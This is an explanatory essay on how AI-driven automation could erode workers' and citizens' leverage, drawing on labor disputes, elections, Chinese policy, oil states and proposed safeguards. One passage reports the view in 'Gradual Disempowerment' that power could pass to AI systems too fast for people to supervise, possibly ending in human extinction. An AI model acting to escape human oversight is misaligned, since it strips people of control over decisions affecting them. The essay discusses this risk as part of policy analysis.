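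Exposure spread evenly across the country avoids the collapse of a single town, but it leaves displaced workers fewer places to move to. It also makes the damage harder to measure, because exposure studies detect only differences between places. If AI reduced employment by 10 percent in an average commuting zone and by 12 percent in the ten most exposed zones, such a study would find a gap of only 2 percentage points.

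### Employers, unions and hiring

Factory owners and their workers could lobby together for tariffs on Chinese goods. But employers benefit from AI, as David Autor told Gardels, so people who lose their jobs to it will have to ask for help without their employer's support, and perhaps against its opposition.

But a company that is making money from AI can afford to share it with workers, unlike a factory that was losing orders to China. Whether it does depends on whether the workers can still withhold something the company needs.

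Hollywood's screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. The Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and makes them tell writers if any material they provide was generated by it. The writers bargained while studios still depended on them for scripts, much as British miners won their 1972 strike while the country still depended on coal. The contract governs how studios use AI in writing, but it doesn't guarantee that they will commission as many scripts as before.

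Most workers in office jobs exposed to AI have no union, and union contracts do little for people a company never hires. If AI mainly reduces hiring, those people will lose the most, and they will be outside the workplace when unions and employers negotiate. Existing workers may even accept reduced hiring in return for keeping their own jobs.

Workers without a union can still threaten to leave. When employers compete for staff, says Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, workers can "demand better wages and conditions". He argues that the government should aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. According to Irwin and Brown, he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

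The job market in late 2026 shows why low unemployment alone doesn't give workers bargaining power. Unemployment was about 4 percent, but wages were rising more slowly than prices. Threatening to quit gives workers little leverage if other companies aren't hiring.

### Elections

Voters have already had some influence. In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses from AI, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). They also campaigned on electricity bills that people blamed on data centers and on children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses of Congress.

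Political campaigns did little to address industrial robots in the places most affected. By contrast, politicians were competing over AI's effect on jobs before it had caused mass layoffs, perhaps partly because AI worries people in every congressional district, including educated people, who are more likely to vote.

It is less clear that these worries changed the election result. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favoring AI safety did well, which made strong legislation more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. Much of that legislation may concern dangerous AI systems or children rather than jobs. Workers could also have less political influence because exposure to AI is spread evenly across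 regions. Autor told Gardels that "there is no clerical capital of America." No member of Congress represents a district that depends on clerical work in the way that some represented furniture towns.

### China's guidance to employers

China's government has gone further, at least in its written policy. In guidance dated October 16, 2026, the State Council's General Office asked companies to warn workers before introducing AI on a large scale and to help them move into other roles. EconoTimes' *China Tells Firms to Pair AI Adoption With Support for Affected Workers* (2026) reports that the guidance also encourages a transition period for people who may lose their jobs and says labor-intensive industries should limit how broadly and quickly they adopt AI. In the late 1990s, by contrast, the government gave state companies quotas for layoffs.

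Chinese workers won this without voting or independent unions. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan traces much of the change to Wuhan, where the technology company Baidu began rolling out driverless taxis in 2024. A taxi company's public letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers spread widely online. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralyzed the service by repeatedly ordering and canceling cars, but he could find no record of it. Several people involved in Chinese AI policy told him that the episode made officials take job losses seriously.

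Sheehan's informal surveys fit that account. In early 2024, about a dozen people who advise on Chinese AI policy ranked job losses sixth out of seven AI risks. In early 2026, a similar group ranked them second. The sample is tiny, but official documents changed in the same direction. A national framework published in September 2025 warned that AI would reduce the value of labor and the demand for it. The Liaoyang protests had shown that Chinese workers could win concessions by threatening public order, and officials now seem to be responding to that threat before mass job losses occur.

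The October guidance consists of requests, so companies may ignore it, especially if their competitors do. A ruling in a Beijing labor dispute may offer firmer protection. An arbitrator ruled that a company had broken the law by firing someone because AI could do the job. Chinese law allows dismissal when circumstances change in ways an employer could not foresee or control, but adopting AI is the employer's own choice. City officials publicized the case, and the state news agency endorsed the arbitrator's reasoning.

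The ruling protects people who already have a contract, so it could make companies more reluctant to hire. It also leaves open what would happen to people who lose their jobs anyway. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has warned against generous welfare, which he says makes people idle, and official plans emphasize retraining more than income support. Sheehan suspects that the authorities see restrictions on firing as a way to buy time by slowing the change.

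## Whether people lose leverage when their work loses value

Chinese officials are trying to slow AI's effect on jobs while their country still depends on people's work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) and *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argue that governments everywhere will have less reason to protect people as they depend less on people's work. In both accounts, people could lose their leverage without anyone planning it.

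### The argument

The two works overlap enough to set out as one argument:

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxes, workers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without force. A company needs staff and customers.
2. AI becomes able to do most of this work better or more cheaply. Competition pushes companies and countries to use it, because those that hold back fall behind.
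3. Money from AI replaces money from people's work, and automated policing and weapons replace people who could refuse an order.
4. Schools, wages and public services bring in less than before, so the incentive to provide them weakens even if every law stays the same.
5. Whoever gains from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

People influence institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people also have influence simply because institutions can't run without them. This influence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society. For example, a state that wanted an educated workforce had to build schools, and one that needed a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights.

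Drago and Laine give the example of Silicon Valley technology companies, which offered free meals and laundry because their employees had rare skills and could leave for a competitor. The perks probably added little to revenue directly, but losing the staff would have been expensive.

The two works differ about who ends up with the power. Drago and Laine mostly expect it to go to the people who control AI companies and governments, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think much of it could pass to AI systems whose decisions are too fast and complex for anyone to supervise, and they consider human extinction a possible result. Evidence from closed mines and factories bears only on the earlier claim that people lose leverage when others stop needing their work, and can't test whether power would pass to AI systems.

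The effect on taxes is the easiest to put into numbers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise by taxing work:

*highest possible revenue as a share of output = labor share ÷ (1 + elasticity × labor share)*

The elasticity measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If it is 0.5, a government could raise at most 46 percent of output by taxing work when the labor share is 60 percent, and less than 10 percent when the labor share is 10 percent. Real taxes are well below these ceilings, but at the lower labor share a government would have to get most of its money from other sources.

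The economist Erik Brynjolfsson had already made a narrower version of the argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022), in which workers' bargaining power depends on whether AI replaces them or makes them more productive. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much farther in an hour, and the number of pilots grew because more people wanted to fly. But workers lose bargaining power when a machine can do their whole job, because the employer no longer needs them.

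Brynjolfsson connects this to a theory of ownership in which people have bargaining power when they control something essential that nobody else can supply. For most of history, much of the knowledge needed to run a business was in its employees' heads, where the owner could not take it. Once that knowledge is in a computer system, a company can own it, copy it and sell it.

Wealth could still be shared in a fully automated economy, but people living on their share would be in what Brynjolfsson calls a "weak bargaining position" if those in control decided to cut it. In the "Turing Trap" of his title, people without power would have no way to get it back. He compares this with free trade, which economists supported on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers. The winners gained power and did not compensate them. The history of Trade Adjustment Assistance fits that description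 fairly well.

Brynjolfsson treats the problem mainly as one of misplaced incentives, unlike the two later works. Researchers like to imitate human abilities, managers find it simpler to replace a worker than to redesign a business, and lawmakers tax work more heavily than capital. If those incentives changed, companies might build more AI that people need to operate. This is a good answer while people still add something to what AI can do, but a less useful one if AI eventually does better without them.

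### Why the powerful make concessions

These arguments resemble an older theory that powerful people share wealth or power when refusing would leave them worse off. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) used it in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them.

In their account, elites extended the vote to prevent unrest and revolution. They could have offered poor relief instead, but everyone knew they could withdraw it once the danger had passed. Extending the vote made the promise of redistribution believable because it changed who would make later decisions.

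The timing of some reforms supports the idea that governments made them out of fear of revolution. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Timing alone can't show that fear was the reason in each country, since the same new ideas were spreading across all of them.

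Elites may also take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson (1999), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, argue that democracy gives the rich a reason to support a coup because it redistributes more of their wealth. The danger is greatest in very unequal countries, which may swing back and forth between democracy and dictatorship. Under this theory, if AI concentrates wealth, it could threaten democracy even before people lose their other leverage.

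A made-up example shows how the value of work enters the calculation. A country produces 100 units of output a year. Its workers can stop 60 of those units, and they can hold out for a tenth of a year:

*cost of the stoppage = 60 × 0.1 = 6*

They demand a concession that costs 4, such as higher pensions. A government that considers only its costs gives in, because refusing would cost 6. Now suppose machines do most of the work, and the workers can stop only 10 units:

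*cost of the stoppage = 10 × 0.1 = 1*

The same government refuses. To raise the cost of refusal to 4, the workers would have to strike for 0.4 of a year, or almost five months, probably without pay.

Workers' leverage in a strike depends on how much output stops, which can change even if their work is as valuable as before. The British government reduced the disruption from a miners' strike by building up stocks of coal. An employer that normally prefers to use people could do something similar by keeping an AI system ready to take over during a strike.

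Workers can also gain leverage from threats other than withholding their work. If unrest would add 5 to the government's losses from refusing them, those losses would return to 6 and the government would give in, even though their work had lost most of its value. Laid-off Chinese workers won some of their back pay by threatening public order when they could no longer stop production. The argument that people would lose all leverage therefore depends on policing being automated as well as jobs. If governments still rely on human police and soldiers, unemployed people keep the leverage that comes from threatening unrest.

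Timing also matters in this example. Suppose the workers can stop 60 units this year but expect to be able to stop only 10 next year. A promise of 4 every year isn't worth much to them, because from next year the government would lose only 1 if they went on strike over a broken promise. They would do better to use their leverage this year to win something hard to take back, such as a vote, a legal right or part ownership of the machines.

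Real governments consider more than what they would lose by refusing to help. Some help people because they think it is right, and many would help to win the next election. The example illustrates how one incentive weakens and isn't a prediction of what a government would do.

### Countries that live on oil

Oil-funded states are the closest real test of the argument because their governments can cover their spending without taxing most people's work. If taxation gives people leverage, these countries should be less democratic than others.

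Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001 that it does, after finding that countries that exported more oil tended to be more authoritarian, even allowing for other differences between them. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a much longer period and did not find that they generally became more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals.

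Comparing countries with each other can give different results from following the same country over time, because many oil-rich countries may have lacked democracy for older reasons, such as how they were governed before anyone found oil. Following the same country over time removes lasting differences of this kind. It is therefore risky to treat the poor democratic record of oil states as proof of what happens when a government stops needing taxpayers.

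A country's institutions before it finds oil also seem to matter. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not.

Norway is the best-known example. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, writes that when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a working legal system. It put the money into a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. Norwegians already had the power to decide how to use the oil money when it arrived.

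Norway also shows that a government's sources of revenue are an unreliable warning sign. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries' budgets start to resemble those of resource states. Taxes on companies supplied only 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, so that share could rise a lot. But by Drago and Laine's figures, oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the five poorest countries in the world. Citizens' lives in the two countries are very different despite these similar shares.

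The threat of revolt may explain some of the differences among dictatorships. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had had a single ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

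Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil money build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as most of the Gulf monarchies did. Omanis therefore seem to have had leverage although their government did not need their taxes. That leverage got them public services but not the power to vote out their ruler. Their experience contradicts Irwin and colleagues' claim that Oman is among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

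Drago and Laine doubt that threats of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI. A ruler who gives in can return to repression later, and AI surveillance could detect a revolt before it starts. Cheap autonomous drones could also defeat an armed uprising. These fears are reasonable, but no government has yet used AI surveillance and drones to hold power with few human supporters.

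Oil differs from AI in other ways. Oil states still need people to run ministries and serve in the army, and they have a reason to develop other industries because the oil may run out. AI could replace officials and soldiers too, and it keeps improving. In these respects, the danger from AI is greater than the experience of oil states suggests. But many of the countries now adopting AI are established democracies, as Norway was when it found oil, and they have a chance to decide who gets the money before most of it arrives.

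### Objections and replies

A vote counts the same however much the voter produces, so elections could protect people long after their work had lost its value. British mining seats became worth competing for in 2019, decades after most of the pits had closed, and American voters in factory towns helped change trade policy after the factories had gone.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections might continue but decide less. Politicians could come to depend on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and voters might be unable to understand those laws. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would also lose less by restricting their rights. Their argument resembles the theories in which voice works only if people can also withhold something.

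The reply identifies a real danger, but it doesn't show that democracies would succumb to it. Politicians who want to stay in office still need votes, and anyone who tries to abolish elections needs officials, judges and soldiers to cooperate. Miners and factory workers kept their votes, but in countries that still depended on most other people's work, so their experience can't show what would happen if that dependence ended.

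Pensioners are another apparent counterexample. Most of them don't work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them and are reluctant to cut their pensions. Pensioners have votes and free time, and most people consider their claim to a pension fair.

But pensioners still have ties to work. Their children would have to support many of them if pensions stopped, and younger workers hope to draw a pension one day. Many people also see a pension as payment for decades of past work. If hardly anyone had a job, new generations would have no past work to be paid for and few working relatives to take their side. It isn't clear how much of pensioners' influence comes from these ties and how much from voting. Pensioners do show that a large group can keep its leverage for decades without working, at least while others work.

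Economists raise a different objection, which is that workers can get a smaller share of output and still earn more. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from a simple relationship:

*hourly wage = labor share × output per hour*

If output is $100 an hour and the labor share is 60 percent, the average wage is $60 an hour. Automation can reduce the labor share and still raise the average wage if it raises output per hour by a larger percentage. Autor and Kausik estimate that in the United States, reducing the labor share by 1 percent of its value would raise the average wage by 2.4 percent. In this example, the share would fall to 59.4 percent, output per hour would rise to about $103.40, and the wage would rise to about $61.40.

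They estimate that wages would also rise in the eleven other industrialized countries they studied. In the United States, they attribute about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share. Most of the rest came from better technology and more capital per worker.

Workers' leverage could rise along with their wages. If AI doubled the made-up country's output to 200 units while the share that workers can stop fell from 60 percent to 40 percent, they could stop 80 units rather than 60. A strike lasting a tenth of a year would stop 8 units instead of 6, and the 4-unit concession would be easier to win.

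In Autor and Kausik's model, each level of capital per worker has a labor share at which wages peak, and automation that pushes the share any lower reduces wages. They estimate that the labor share is still above that point in all twelve countries they studied. But their data end in 2021 at the latest, so they can't show what would happen if AI could do most jobs. The model also assumes competitive markets. If the labor share is falling because companies have gained market power, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall too.

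Autor and Kausik don't think higher wages would solve the political problem. When labor's share of income falls, a larger share goes to the owners of capital, who are a small part of the population. Workers could be better paid than ever and still have less influence than a few very rich owners. Autor and Kausik warn of dangers like those in mineral-rich countries.

People could also keep leverage as owners and consumers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a group of experts who expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economy. Even those in the group who expect nearly complete automation think people will take part in the economy as owners of capital and consumers.

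Companies need customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, according to Kulveit and colleagues. But most consumers have money to spend because they work. Drago and Laine argue that companies, governments and wealthy individuals could increasingly sell to one another, trading in land, energy, computing power and robots. Businesses that serve ordinary people would shrink as their customers ran out of money. Such an economy is possible, but many existing companies would lose most of their sales during the transition, giving them a strong reason to support payments to consumers.

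Owning capital gives people income without work, but it may not preserve their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting out rich. A retired teacher with shares in an index fund would be in a much weaker position than those aristocrats were. Owners also need courts and police to enforce their property rights, so their leverage depends partly on the government's.

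A more basic objection is that culture, law and habit can hold a society together even when incentives work against it. Drago and Laine accept that incentives don't decide everything, but think they usually determine the outcome in the long run. They borrow an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article on competition between states. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite held power. Iron was common enough to equip whole armies, so power spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

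Examples like this are easy to pick in hindsight, and the changes involved took a very long time. Norway's experience suggests that good institutions can last for generations when the incentives are poor. That may be long enough to matter a great deal, even if Drago and Laine are right about the long run.

### Which safeguards protect which leverage

A safeguard can keep people fed without giving them any leverage. The table shows what each of the main proposals could protect.

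| Safeguard | Leverage it could protect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on AI use | None directly, but they replace lost revenue | The government no longer depends on people's earnings |
| Equal taxes on work and capital | Work | Fails if AI becomes far cheaper than people |
| Public ownership stakes | Ownership, if citizens control them | A government may be able to cut the payments |
| Stronger elections and courts | Votes | A later government may weaken them |
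| Human control of policing and the military | Obedience | Rival countries may automate |

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI by the token, the small piece of text or other data that AI companies use to measure and bill for usage. A 10 percent tax would raise 10 cents for every dollar a customer is billed. The cloud company that runs the AI system would check the token count, because the AI company could understate it. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI, so countries without their own AI companies would also get revenue.

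The proposal exempts AI that businesses buy to produce something else, so an accounting firm that replaced its staff with AI would apparently owe nothing on the systems it used. The exemption avoids discouraging investment, but the tax would do little to make employers choose people over machines and would mainly protect the government's budget.

A government that relies on taxing AI would look more like an oil state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state collects the money from AI and hands it out, people stop depending on employers but start depending on the state. The government would then have leverage over them. The payments could still prevent a great deal of hardship, so this risk is a reason to care about who can change them rather than to refuse them.

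Brynjolfsson's tax proposal does more to protect bargaining power at work. He imagines two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The first company and its workers pay income and payroll taxes that the second avoids. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37 percent on income from work and 20 percent on long-term investment gains. Taxing these two kinds of income more equally would give companies less reason to automate jobs that people do nearly as well.

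Drago and Laine also want to prolong the period in which companies need people, by developing AI tools that workers direct rather than agents that replace them. They don't expect that period to last forever, but extending it would give people more time to acquire shares, skills and political rights while they still have something to bargain with.

Public ownership stakes are meant for the period after that. Drago and Laine suggest a public fund that owns part of highly automated companies and must pay citizens a set percentage. At the size of Norway's fund, a 3 percent annual payout would be about $9,000 per person, which would help a family a lot but not replace most people's wages.

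People's leverage depends on who controls the shares. If a government can reduce the payout with an ordinary law, citizens are back in the weak position that Brynjolfsson describes. Shares that people own individually, with a vote at company meetings, would be harder to take away and would give them some say over how companies use AI. But people in need of money might sell them, and ownership could become concentrated again. Drago and Laine would also bar AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, which would keep ownership with humans, though possibly only a few.

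Stronger democratic institutions protect the vote, which people need to defend the other safeguards. Drago and Laine call for campaign finance reform, tougher anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures. Speed matters because a president or prime minister with advanced AI could act long before a court ruled. But Drago and Laine think institutional reforms would be unstable alone, because the incentive to undo them would remain. The evidence from oil states is somewhat more encouraging, at least for countries that strengthen their institutions first.

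None of these measures deals directly with police and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues recommend laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions. If those laws covered the use of force, a government that wanted to suppress its citizens would still need many people to cooperate, and some might refuse.

Such laws would be hard to maintain if other countries gained a military advantage by automating. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same problem with most limits on AI's influence, because the countries and companies that ignore them could become richer and more powerful than those that comply. They call such limits "stopgaps" and think the limits will work only if countries coordinate.
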